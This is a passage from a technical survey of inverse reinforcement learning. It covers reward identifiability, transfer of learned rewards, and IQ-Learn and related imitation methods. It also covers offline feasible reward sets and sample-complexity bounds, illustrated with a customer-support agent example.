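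Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two agents with the same reward but different discounts or transition probabilities determine that reward up to a constant, if the two settings differ enough. A shop might happen to have such data from before and after it changed couriers. It would have to assume that the agents' goals stayed the same, and would need good estimates of the transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues note that when the two settings are nearly alike, the equations can be so ill-conditioned that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

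Kim and colleagues looked for conditions under which a single environment is enough to identify the reward. They first show that when each action has only one possible result and the starting state is fixed, maximum-entropy behaviour determines the total reward of every trajectory, up to a constant. This applies to single replies from a language model. If the writer is noisily optimal with known reliability, the log-probabilities determine how much better one complete reply is than another to the same prompt. They don't determine how a reply's total reward is divided among its tokens, or how replies to different prompts compare.

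Individual rewards are harder to identify. Suppose a mouse must move at every step through a maze whose squares alternate between black and white. All paths of a given length from the same start visit the same number of black squares, so adding a point to every black square changes all the totals equally and doesn't affect the mouse's behaviour. If the mouse can stand still somewhere, the counts differ between paths and the ambiguity goes away. Kim and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic problems in which the agent can reach any state from any other. If the reward stays the same over time and episodes are long enough, behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when the lengths of the possible loops have no common factor greater than 1. They advise neuroscientists to build mazes in which the mouse can stay put. The result doesn't help with text, because a growing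 reply never returns to an earlier state.

Another route is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, as AIRL does for its recovery guarantee. Any preference between two actions must then come from where they lead. If actions have certain results, and a and b lead to s′ and s″,

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ(V(s′) − V(s″))

Each choice compares two possible next states. If a chain of such comparisons connects all the states, the comparisons determine V up to a constant, and V then determines the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient when transitions are deterministic, and they criticise Fu and colleagues' earlier statement of it as imprecise. Text doesn't meet the condition, because a writer only ever chooses between continuations that differ in their last token, so no chain connects a short text to a longer one.

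### Harmless for copying, harmful for transfer

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how we use the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this an application's ambiguity tolerance. We don't need to identify the true reward if every compatible reward leads to the same result, as when we train a policy in the original environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that if the demonstrator is noisily optimal in the assumed way, all compatible rewards rank all policies identically in that environment, including suboptimal ones.

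Now suppose the shop's order system breaks, so that half of all look-ups fail and end the chat with no further reward. Under reward A, a look-up followed by a replacement is now worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, so the agent should switch to vouchers, which are worth 1. Under reward B, the look-up is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0.5 × (−8) = 5.4, so a policy trained on B will keep looking up orders. The 9 points for a look-up used to be offset by the −8 that always followed, but now the −8 follows only half the time.

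We could fix B by giving the 9 points only when a look-up succeeds. The average is then 4.5 − 3.6 = 0.9, as under A, and shaping in this form leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged under any dynamics with the same discount. But a reward that depends on the next state adds a new ambiguity, because behaviour in the original environment reflects only the reward's average over the possible next states.

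Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both rewards reverse these signs for moves to the left. Both average 1 when the agent tries to go right, so they produce the same behaviour. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first reward makes the agent go right and the second makes it go left.

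Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the transition probabilities change. Whatever average values we choose for those states and actions in the new environment, some reward has them and still fits the old behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that the guarantee fails even for tiny changes in the dynamics or the discount. In these worst-case results, some compatible reward will transfer badly, but a method that favours simple rewards might never select the odd one with −1 and 2. However, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can guarantee transfer without identifying the reward completely.

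### Goals or irrationality?

So far we have assumed that we know how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p. The planner is the process, including any biases, that turns a reward into a policy. We see only the policy p(R), and we want to recover R.

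Any reward can explain the observed policy if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs that policy. Suppose an agent almost never pays refunds. It may be rational and dislike refunds. It may instead love refunds but always choose the worst action by its own reward, since reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. Or it may want nothing and act from habit. Watching the agent in more environments resolves the ambiguity of shaping, but it need not resolve this one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy we choose on the agent's behalf, there is a reward that fits the behaviour and under which our policy's shortfall from the optimum is at least half the largest possible.

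Most of their paper argues that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A short program can turn the observed policy into the habit explanation, or into one where the agent greedily collects a reward for doing exactly what it does, so both are close to the simplest possible. The sensible explanation and its negative are about equally complex. The sensible explanation must also record how strong each human bias is (for instance, that an irrelevant number sways people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine), and the policy alone doesn't determine which of these effects count as mistakes. They support this last step with a qualitative argument and label their conclusion a conjecture. They prove the rest, assuming a "reasonable" programming language.

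One objection builds on that qualification. Program length depends on the language, so the true pair could have the shortest program in a language built for the purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this, but such a language would already contain the answer. A second objection is that people work out each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share assumptions about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them.

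Other researchers have tried to supply the missing assumptions. Skalse and Abate describe work that builds in particular human tendencies, such as Evans and colleagues' model of people who discount the future inconsistently. They also describe a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn the planner from data, separately from the reward, which ran into significant practical difficulties. None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, and they themselves hope that a few modest assumptions will be enough. Noisy optimality is already one such assumption. It rules out the perverse agent by assumption, and the remaining question is how much harm it does when it is slightly wrong.

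### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate. The model that assumes an optimal demonstrator tolerates none. The maximum-entropy model tolerates a wrong value of β, the demonstrator's reliability, because that error only rescales the inferred reward. It tolerates no other error if the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly.

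Mistakes in the demonstrations matter less if we only need the best policy. The model behind Bayesian IRL still leads to that policy as long as the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state is the optimal one, however the mistakes are distributed. For example, a tired agent may often forget to offer a replacement when that is the best reply, but the model still leads to the right policy as long as no other reply is more common.

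Errors about the discount are more serious. The agent with reward A looks up orders 75% of the time. If we already know the other three rewards and infer only the one for looking up the order, using the correct γ of 0.9 gives 0, which is right. If we assume γ = 0.5, we underestimate how much the later replacement matters to the agent, and we make up the difference by wrongly crediting the look-up itself with 0.93 points. Skalse and Abate prove that even a very small error in the assumed discount or transition probabilities can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

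Skalse and Abate prove something similar about small errors in the observed policy. An agent who offers vouchers 50.1% of the time and refunds 49.9% prefers vouchers, and one with the figures reversed prefers refunds, so a tiny difference in behaviour can correspond to opposite rewards. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because both preferences are slight. They acknowledge that their proof concerns rewards very close to zero, which may be rare in practice.

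Leaving things out of the model also distorts the reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that when the recorded state is incomplete, the learned reward can absorb the demonstrator's beliefs and constraints. An agent who wrongly believes that refunds take a month will seem to dislike refunds, and one who can't give refunds above the shop's £50 limit will seem to dislike large ones. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which wrong assumptions about the available options sometimes made the inference fail catastrophically. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who simulated several known human biases and found that assuming the wrong model of the demonstrator could cause large errors in the reward. The errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

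## How does IQ-Learn get a reward from a single learned function?

A soft Q-function determines both a policy and a reward. The policy is exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), and the reward is Q(s,a) minus the discounted value of the next state. IQ-Learn (inverse soft-Q learning) therefore learns only Q, which let Garg and colleagues replace the adversarial training of a reward and a policy with a single maximisation over Q.

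### From a reward to a Q-function and back

The derivation starts from the definition of the soft Q-function, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · average V(s′). Moving the last term to the other side gives

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · average V(s′)

Garg and colleagues call this the inverse soft Bellman operator, because the ordinary soft Bellman operator goes from a reward to a Q-function. Suppose a support agent can send a replacement or pay a refund, with Q-values of 2 and 1. Then the soft value of the current state is V = ln(e² + e¹) = 2.31, and the agent sends a replacement with probability exp(2 − 2.31), or 73%. If the state after the replacement has a soft value of 1.5 and γ is 0.9, the reward for sending it is 2 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.65.

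For a fixed policy π, the map between rewards and Q-functions is one-to-one. The value of a state under π, written V^π(s), is the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) over the policy's actions. Each Q gives exactly one reward, which we get by subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state from Q(s,a). Each reward also gives exactly one Q, because when γ is below 1, repeatedly applying the ordinary Bellman operator converges to the same function from any starting point. We can therefore rewrite a problem about rewards as a problem about Q-functions without losing any solutions, though this doesn't remove the ambiguity of rewards.

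The problem to rewrite is the maximum-entropy contest, which maximises E_demo[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r) over rewards after minimising it over policies. The policy's return plus its entropy is, by definition, the average soft value of the states where episodes start. Substituting this and the formula for r gives

E_demo[Q(s,a) − γV^π(s′)] − (1 − γ) · average V^π(s₀) − ψ

The factor 1 − γ appears because the averages are now per step instead of totals over an episode.

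Next comes the minimisation over policies, which in earlier methods required reinforcement learning. V^π(s) equals the log-sum-exp value V(s) minus the KL divergence between π and exp(Q − V), a measure of how much the two distributions differ. It is therefore highest when π is exactly exp(Q − V). Since V^π enters the objective with a minus sign, this policy also gives the minimum, and the inner problem has a formula for its answer. Only Q is left:

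maximise over Q: E_demo[φ(Q(s,a) − γ · average V(s′))] − (1 − γ) · average V(s₀)

Here φ(r) is the reward minus its penalty. V is a convex function of Q and enters with a negative sign, so the objective is concave as long as φ is concave and increasing. The objective has a single peak, at the soft Q-function of the reward that solves the original problem. Garg and colleagues prove this for finite sets of states and actions, treating each Q-value as an independent variable. The objective is generally not concave in the weights of a neural network, so the proof does not cover training one.

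IQ-Learn is more complex with continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints. The sum over actions inside V becomes an integral that is usually intractable, so Garg and colleagues train a second network to approximate exp(Q − V).

### What the penalty does to the reward

Their main choice of penalty corresponds to the χ² divergence:

φ(r) = r − r²/(4α)

A larger α means a weaker penalty here. (Garg and colleagues also write the penalty as αr², where a larger α makes it stronger.) Raising the reward of a logged action helps the objective until that reward reaches 2α, where the penalty begins to outweigh the gain. Beyond that point φ decreases and the simple concavity argument fails, but Garg and colleagues show that the solution is still unique. For a given policy, the best reward is

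r(s,a) = 2α · (1 − ρ_π(s,a) ÷ ρ_demo(s,a))

The agent in the earlier example answers one recurring complaint with a replacement 70% of the time, a refund 20% and a voucher 10%. Without a penalty, the reward for a replacement is 1.25 higher than for a refund, which is 0.69 higher than for a voucher. With α = 1, the rewards are 0.31, −0.54 and −1.05, so the gaps shrink to 0.85 and 0.51. The policy also spreads its choices more evenly, giving the three replies 59, 25 and 15% of the time. The penalty makes the average reward over the log zero, which fixes the absolute level of the rewards that was arbitrary without it. As α grows, the policy approaches the agent's percentages and the gaps return to 1.25 and 0.69.

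### The offline objective

The starting-state term causes trouble when the log is small. A single demonstration has a single starting state, and Garg and colleagues found that estimating the term from starting states alone led to overfitting. They used a telescoping sum instead. As with potential shaping, the later values cancel along a trajectory, so the discounted differences V(s) − γV(s′) add up to V(s₀). This holds whichever policy produced the trajectory, so the demonstrator's transitions can stand in for the starting states:

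(1 − γ) · average V(s₀) = E_demo[V(s) − γV(s′)]

In a finite log the two sides agree only approximately, but every logged transition now contributes to the estimate. When we subtract it from the average reward, Q(s,a) − γV(s′), the next-state values cancel and leave Q(s,a) − V(s). With the χ² penalty, the offline objective is

minimise over Q: −E_demo[Q(s,a) − V(s)] + (1/4α) · E_demo[(Q(s,a) − γ · average V(s′))²]

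Q(s,a) − V(s) is log π(a|s), so the first term is the behaviour cloning loss. The second term penalises the square of the recovered reward. For the replacement with a reward of 0.65, with α = 1, the cloning loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 and the penalty is 0.65² ÷ 4 = 0.11.

The cloning term treats each state separately. Only the penalty connects a state to the next one, so offline IQ-Learn can use the environment's dynamics only through the penalty. Garg and colleagues tested this connection with one demonstration on CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. Training was stable with γ = 0.99, but setting γ = 0, which removes the next state from the penalty, made training unstable and sharply reduced the policy's return.

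Randomness in the environment also biases the penalty, because a log usually shows only one outcome of each action. Squaring Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for that outcome adds, on average, γ² times the variance of V(s′) to the intended penalty, which favours Q-functions that value all possible outcomes alike. The extra term is zero when each action has only one possible outcome.

### Which of the compatible rewards does it choose?

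Adding 5 to both Q-values in the first example leaves the probability of a replacement at 73% but raises its recovered reward from 0.65 to 5.65. More generally, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* proves that adding any function of the state to Q changes only the penalty in IQ-Learn's objective. The data determine the policy, and the penalty selects one of the rewards that fit it. The penalty favors small rewards, so its selection provides no evidence about the true reward.

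In the earlier example, the agent can offer a voucher or look up the order first. If reward A were the true reward, and we had unlimited data and a very weak penalty, IQ-Learn would reproduce the agent's choices. Among the rewards compatible with those choices, it would pick the one with the smallest average square over the log.

| Action | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a voucher | 1 | −0.35 |
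| Look up the order | 0 | 0.12 |
| Send a replacement, after the look-up | 2 | 0.37 |
| Pay a refund, after the look-up | 1 | −0.63 |

The rewards in both columns produce the same behaviour in the original shop. When half of all look-ups fail, switching to vouchers is better under the true reward. Under the recovered reward, however, a look-up is worth 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.29 and a voucher −0.35, so a policy trained on it would keep looking up orders. Garg and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they cannot simply be moved to another environment.

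Outside information can pin down the true rewards. If we knew that a voucher and a refund are each worth 1, we could combine this with the agent's choice probabilities to recover the true rewards of 0 and 2 for the other actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* describes a 2025 method by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues that uses this approach. Like IQ-Learn, it learns Q directly, but instead of preferring small rewards, it requires Q to match the known reward of one "anchor" action in each state, and few logs come with this information.

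### The experiments

Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn both offline and online, and their most striking results come from the online tests.

| Setting | Tasks | Demonstrations | IQ-Learn's return (demonstrator's in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | CartPole, Acrobot, LunarLander | 1 to 15 | With one demonstration, equal to the demonstrator on Acrobot and close on CartPole |
| Online | Simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator | 1 | Humanoid 5,227 (5,313); Ant 4,363 (4,700); Hopper 3,546 (3,533) |
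| Online | Atari video games | 20 | Space Invaders 807 (823); Breakout 320 (376); BeamRider 3,025 (4,295) |

The three offline tasks are small: balancing the pole, swinging up a two-part pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. The researchers made them harder by keeping only every 20th step of the demonstrations, or every fifth for the spacecraft. IQ-Learn outperformed behaviour cloning and three other offline methods on all three.

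On Humanoid with one demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, compared with 645 for ValueDICE, an earlier method that also learns a Q-function, and 233 for GAIL. But IQ-Learn had trained by interacting with the simulator, so its score doesn't show how well it would do from logged demonstrations alone. The MuJoCo demonstrators were also unusually well suited to IQ-Learn, because Garg and colleagues had trained them with soft actor-critic, which maximises reward plus entropy. This made them close to noisily optimal in just the way IQ-Learn assumes.

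Two further tests compared offline and online learning. In the first, the spacecraft started near the top-left corner instead of the top centre, where the demonstrations began. The offline learner tended to fly off the screen, while the online learner, given ten demonstrations, learned to move sideways to the centre and then land as the demonstrator did. In the second, a simulated arm had to reach a target whose position changed every episode. With 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn scored 325 offline and 735 online, against about 990 for the demonstrator. In both tests, the offline learner could not apply the penalty in states that were missing from the log.

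The researchers tested the learned rewards by measuring their correlation with the true ones. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the correlation was 0.99 for IQ-Learn, compared with 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, another earlier method. IQ-Learn also reached 0.99 on CartPole, but 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on the Atari game Pong. The Hopper figure compares total rewards over whole episodes, which is a weak test of the reward for any single action. Potential shaping largely cancels in such totals, so a reward could have a correlation near 1 and still produce a poor policy when the dynamics change. In a small grid world, IQ-Learn recovered rewards very similar to those of classical maximum-entropy IRL, more than three times as fast. This supports the derivation, although the classical method has the same ambiguity.

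### SQIL: a reward of one or zero

Two years before IQ-Learn, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, had proposed imitating a demonstrator without learning a reward at all. The learner receives a reward of 1 for every demonstrated transition and 0 for every transition it produces itself, and trains a soft Q-function on an equal mixture of the two. Writing r_Q for the reward implied by Q, the loss is

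E_demo[(r_Q − 1)²] + λ · E_own[r_Q²]

where E_own averages over the learner's own transitions. Expanding the first square gives r_Q² − 2r_Q + 1. By the telescoping sum, the average of r_Q over the demonstrations is the average of log π(a|s) plus a term for the starting states. So SQIL raises the likelihood of the demonstrated actions while penalising squared rewards. Reddy and colleagues showed that it matches a regularised form of behaviour cloning apart from that starting-state term. IQ-Learn's offline objective has nearly the same form, but its penalty covers only demonstrated transitions.

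SQIL's extra penalty term lets it learn to value actions that lead from unfamiliar states back to demonstrated ones. It outperformed behaviour cloning on a range of games and control tasks. However, SQIL needs to interact with the environment to achieve this, and Garg and colleagues found it uncompetitive offline.

Once the learner acts like the demonstrator, the fixed labels become inconsistent because the same action is labeled 1 when it comes from the log and 0 when it comes from the learner. Reddy and colleagues kept this from causing harm in practice by stopping training when the loss reached its minimum. Garg and colleagues argue that this inconsistency leaves SQIL without a fixed point to converge to.

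### ValueDICE and the return of behaviour cloning

ValueDICE, by Kostrikov and colleagues, came closer to IQ-Learn's offline form. It aims to minimise the KL divergence between the policy's state-action distribution, ρ_π, and the demonstrator's, ρ_demo, which amounts to reinforcement learning with the reward log(ρ_demo ÷ ρ_π). *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) explains that ValueDICE learns the Q-function for this reward directly. ValueDICE can therefore be used offline, but it still trains Q and the policy against each other. Garg and colleagues add that its gradient estimates are biased and its policy updates can move away from the solution.

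ValueDICE had beaten behaviour cloning offline with a single demonstration. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, asked whether the algorithm itself explained this result. Offline, its objective involves only states in the log, so it doesn't specify what to do in other states. They proved that when γ = 0 and the states can be listed in a table, the behaviour-cloning policy is one of its optimal solutions. They could not prove this for larger γ, but they proved that behaviour cloning is the only solution for a related method, which matches distributions by their absolute differences, when there is one demonstration and a finite horizon.

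Experiments by Li and colleagues also support this. Behaviour cloning performed well early in training and then overfitted. With a small amount of weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, it nearly matched the demonstrator, as ValueDICE did. ValueDICE had its own regulariser and performed poorly without it. Given ten demonstrations with only every 20th step kept, ValueDICE failed even with access to the simulator.

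Li and colleagues explain why a policy can learn so much from one complete demonstration in MuJoCo. The simulator is almost deterministic and the starting positions vary little, so a policy that copies the demonstrator rarely reaches an unfamiliar state. IQ-Learn's one-demonstration MuJoCo results are therefore weaker evidence for the method, because Garg and colleagues also used complete demonstrations there. Its offline results are better evidence of an advantage over cloning, because those demonstrations had most of their steps removed, which makes cloning struggle. Still, IQ-Learn's offline objective turns into behaviour cloning as the penalty weakens, so any improvement must come from the penalty or from how the network generalises.

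### Endings and runaway rewards

To keep training stable on MuJoCo, Garg and colleagues departed from their derivation of IQ-Learn by penalising squared rewards on the policy's transitions as well as the demonstrator's. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) point out that the penalty then depends on the policy, so exp(Q − V) no longer solves the inner problem.

They also explain why the change helps. In the original version, the best reward for a given policy has no lower limit, because the ratio ρ_π ÷ ρ_demo can be arbitrarily large. With an equal mixture of both kinds of transition, the best reward is

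r(s,a) = (1/c) · (ρ_demo(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)) ÷ (ρ_demo(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a))

where c is the strength of the penalty. This always lies between −1/c and 1/c. Training then amounts to pulling the demonstrator's rewards towards one constant and the policy's towards another, much as SQIL does with 1 and 0.

A second defect is that IQ-Learn gives the final state of an episode a value of zero. This encourages the policy to end episodes early when the rewards for ordinary steps are mostly negative, and to prolong them when the rewards are mostly positive. Al-Hafez and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a task in which a point had to reach a green area while avoiding a red one; entering the red area ended the episode. The demonstrator never entered the red area. IQ-Learn penalised entering it too little, and its policy did not consistently reach the green area.

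LS-IQ treats the final state as if its reward continued forever. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a final state that only the policy reaches is worth −1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = −100 instead of 0. This solved the toy task, and across six simulated robots LS-IQ matched or outperformed the other methods tested, including IQ-Learn.

The LS-IQ change that helped most was pulling the Q-value of every demonstrated action towards the same maximum, which had only an intuitive justification. This is reasonable for imitation, but it leaves less room for the recovered reward to differ between better and worse demonstrated actions. Restoring the link between penalty and policy had a stronger theoretical justification but made little difference to performance.

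### Work since 2025

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, question IQ-Learn's central step of solving for the policy first and then optimising Q. They argue that without entropy and a reward penalty, the resulting objective in Q can have sharp corners and be hard to optimise, which is why IQ-Learn depends so heavily on both terms. Their method, SPOIL, drops both and reverses the order. In each round, it finds the Q-function under which the current policy scores worst relative to the demonstrator on the logged states, then shifts the policy slightly towards actions with high Q-values.

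The reversal lets them bound how far the policy's return falls short of the demonstrator's. If every policy's Q-function is a weighted sum of known features, the number of samples needed for a shortfall of ε grows as 1/ε². For more general Q-functions, it grows as 1/ε⁴. Neither bound requires assumptions about how the demonstrator chooses actions, whereas guarantees for behaviour cloning usually require the demonstrator's policy to belong to a known class. Moulin and colleagues describe these as the first rigorous guarantees for imitation methods that learn Q-functions from demonstrations. The guarantees cover the policy's return but not recovery of the true reward. In offline tests on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn and better than behaviour cloning.

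Other researchers have kept IQ-Learn's basic design and changed the parts that caused problems. *RIZE* (2025) makes the penalty on the implicit reward adaptive. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ to train a drone to fly at high speed using a camera, and again changes how final states are handled to make training more stable. *DO-IQS* (2025) adapts the offline form to optimal stopping, where the method must infer when to stop a process.

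The reward is simplest to recover when each action leads to a known next state, because there is no need to average over possible next states. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) uses IQ-Learn in such a setting, learning from expert placements and then computing the reward as Q(s,a) − γV(s′). Text generation also has known next states, and *Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies the IQ-Learn objective there with γ = 1.

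## What is lost when the data are few and no new data can be collected?

A log may contain too few demonstrations to show what the demonstrator usually does. It may also be too narrow, with no record of where other actions would have led. For example, more chats from the same support agent make the estimates of the agent's habits more precise, but they don't show how customers would respond to replies the agent never tries.

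### Small logs and narrow logs

Take the agent who answers one recurring complaint with a replacement 70% of the time, a refund 20% and a voucher 10%. From ten chats, split seven, two and one, we estimate that a replacement is worth 1.25 points more than a refund. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.32 to 2.82, so we can't be sure that the agent prefers replacements. With 1,000 chats in the same proportions, the interval shrinks to between 1.10 and 1.41. Ten chats also have a 35% chance of containing no voucher, in which case the estimated reward for vouchers would have no lower limit.

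An agent who always gives the same reply in the same situation is easier to learn from, because one example of each situation is enough. The log then has to be large enough to include the rare situations. If a type of complaint appears in 1% of chats, we need about 300 chats to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Now suppose the agent always sends a replacement, after which the chat closes and the customer posts no review. The agent could phone the customer instead but never does. Consider a reward that gives 1 point for dealing with the complaint in either way, and 1 more if the customer then posts a public review. If a phone call never leads to a review, the agent's return of 1 is the best possible, and the reward fits. If a call always leads to a review, the best possible return is 2, and the reward doesn't fit. The log is the same in both cases, however long it is. *Reward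 Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) uses an example with this structure to prove that no algorithm can always estimate from a narrow log how well a reward fits the demonstrator.

The error in the recovered reward can be arbitrarily large. If calls don't lead to reviews, a reward of 1,000 points for a review fits the demonstrations as well as a reward of 1. But calls may in fact provoke reviews, and the agent may never phone anyone because the true reward for a review is −1,000. A policy trained in the real shop on the recovered reward would then phone every customer.

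### Which rewards can a narrow log rule out?

Even with unlimited data, many rewards explain the same behaviour, so Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an IRL method should output all of them, a collection called the feasible reward set. Their definition requires the demonstrator to be optimal in every state, including states that never occur in the log. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) relaxes this for offline use, requiring only that the demonstrator earns the highest possible return from the usual starting point. A reward then doesn't have to explain what the demonstrator would do in chats it never enters.

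The relaxed set still depends on where untried actions lead, so Lazzati and colleagues bound it between two learnable sets. The smaller set contains the rewards that fit under every transition model consistent with the log, and the larger set contains those that fit under at least one such model. They prove that no tighter bounds can be learned from the same data. The following three rewards from the phone-call example illustrate these sets.

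| Reward | If calls end quietly | If calls lead to reviews | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a replacement, 0 for everything else | The agent is optimal | The agent is optimal | Fits |
| 1 for either response, plus 1 for a review | The agent is optimal | The agent falls 1 point short | Undecided |
| 1 for a replacement, 3 for a call | The agent falls 2 points short | The agent falls 2 points short | Doesn't fit |

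These verdicts depend on knowing exactly what happens after a replacement. A finite log gives only an estimate, which can put a reward in the wrong set. Lazzati and colleagues address this with pessimism, which in offline reinforcement learning means giving no credit to anything the data don't support. Their algorithm PIRLO treats all transition probabilities close to the observed frequencies as possible, with a margin that narrows as the log grows. A reward enters the smaller set only if the agent's action, valued under the least favourable of these possibilities, still does at least as well as every alternative valued under the most favourable. For the larger set, PIRLO excludes a reward only if the agent's action, valued under the most favourable possibility, still does worse than some alternative valued under the least favourable.

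Whatever the size of the log, with high probability every reward in the smaller set fits and the larger set contains every reward that fits. A short log only leaves more rewards undecided. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using PIRLO to check rewards that other IRL methods produce, and they tried it on highway driving data. The extra caution adds a term to the required number of trajectories. This term grows with the sixth power of trajectory length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64.

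They also prove a result they call "a bitter lesson". If the log comes entirely from a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state, every reward function in the smaller set gives that action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in that state. The only reward functions we can be certain about therefore amount to instructions to copy the demonstrator.

In the earlier example, a voucher is worth 1 point to the agent, looking up the order 0, and sending a replacement afterwards 2. If the agent always looks up the order and sends a replacement, the true reward isn't in the smaller set, because it gives the unused voucher more immediate reward than the look-up. The log also doesn't rule out that a voucher leads to something even better.

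Lazzati and colleagues show that this restriction disappears for an action once we know where it leads, provided it leads somewhere different from the demonstrator's action. We could learn this from a few chats in which trainees offered vouchers. For single replies from a language model, we already know the transitions.

### Degrees of fit

The feasible set can also be hard to learn in large problems. Lazzati and colleagues (2025) prove that learning it can require seeing the demonstrator act in every state, even if the rewards and transitions are linear in known features. That linear structure is enough to make ordinary reinforcement learning efficient.

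Their alternative is to measure how badly a reward fits:

misfit of r = best possible return under r − the demonstrator's return under r

Suppose the agent always sends a replacement. Two candidate rewards both assign 1 to a refund, and the first assigns 0.99 to a replacement while the second assigns 0. Neither belongs to the feasible set, but the first has a misfit of 0.01 and the second a misfit of 1. Inverse reinforcement learning then becomes a classification problem, in which the algorithm accepts a candidate reward if its misfit is below a chosen threshold.

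Offline, the best possible return depends on actions missing from the log, so Lazzati and colleagues calculate a best-case and a worst-case misfit. Their algorithm estimates the demonstrator's return by averaging the candidate reward over the logged trajectories. It then works backwards through the episode to find the best possible return twice, first assuming that every unlogged action leads to the worst next state, then that it leads to the best. Subtracting the demonstrator's return from the first result gives the best-case misfit, and subtracting it from the second gives the worst-case misfit. For the reward that gives an extra point for a review, the best-case misfit is 0 and the worst-case misfit is 1.

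The bound on the number of trajectories needed to estimate the transitions is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the log. If the rarest reply appears in one chat in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the bound is ten times larger. The offline algorithm works only when we can list the states in a table, and Lazzati and colleagues leave larger problems for future work.

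Accepting a small misfit is also a way around the bitter lesson, since the accepted rewards need not all favour the demonstrator's action. But misfit depends only on how well the demonstrator does under a reward. A reward of zero everywhere has a misfit of zero, and two rewards with the same misfit can differ completely in which untried action is best. A low misfit is therefore necessary for a good reward if the demonstrator is optimal, but far from sufficient.

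### How many demonstrations are enough?

*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) gives a bound for the offline case. Its method estimates the transition probabilities and the expert's choices from the log, then uses them to calculate a reward for every possible combination of state values and losses from non-expert actions. It subtracts a penalty from each reward. The penalty shrinks as an action appears more often in the log, and is largest for an action that never appears.

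With high probability, the estimated rewards are then never higher than the true ones, so no policy scores better than it deserves. The estimate only has to be accurate for one good policy, because the penalty keeps poorly understood alternatives from overtaking it. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is enough for a policy trained on the estimated reward to do well under the true one. The method needs the number of logged episodes, K, to be at least of the order of

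H⁴ · S · C\* · log N ÷ ε² + H² · S · C\* · η ÷ ε

The symbols have these meanings:

- H is the number of steps in an episode.
- S is the number of states.
- C\* measures how poorly the log covers the policy we want to evaluate. It adds up, over all states, actions and steps, how often that policy takes the action divided by how often the log's policy does, and then divides the total by H · S.
- log N measures how many different candidate rewards we want to estimate at once. At worst it is about as large as S.
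- ε is the error we allow in the value of that policy under any of the candidate rewards.
- η is 1 divided by the probability of the expert's rarest action. It is zero if the log instead labels each action as one the expert would or wouldn't take.

The bound leaves out a constant and some logarithms. For example, suppose there is a single state and a single step, and we want to evaluate a policy that always phones the customer. If the logged agents phoned 5% of the time, C\* is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. If they phoned 1% of the time, it is 100. If they never phoned, it is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

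Suppose there are 100 states, log N is 100, and we allow an error of 1 point. If we ignore the constant and logarithms, the first term gives the following numbers.

| Steps per episode (H) | Coverage (C\*) | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 million |
| 20 | 1 | 1.6 billion |
| 10 | 20 | 2 billion |
| 20 | 20 | 32 billion |

Halving the allowed error multiplies each figure by four. The second term is usually much smaller. In the first row, it adds about 1 million episodes if the expert's rarest action has a probability of 1%.

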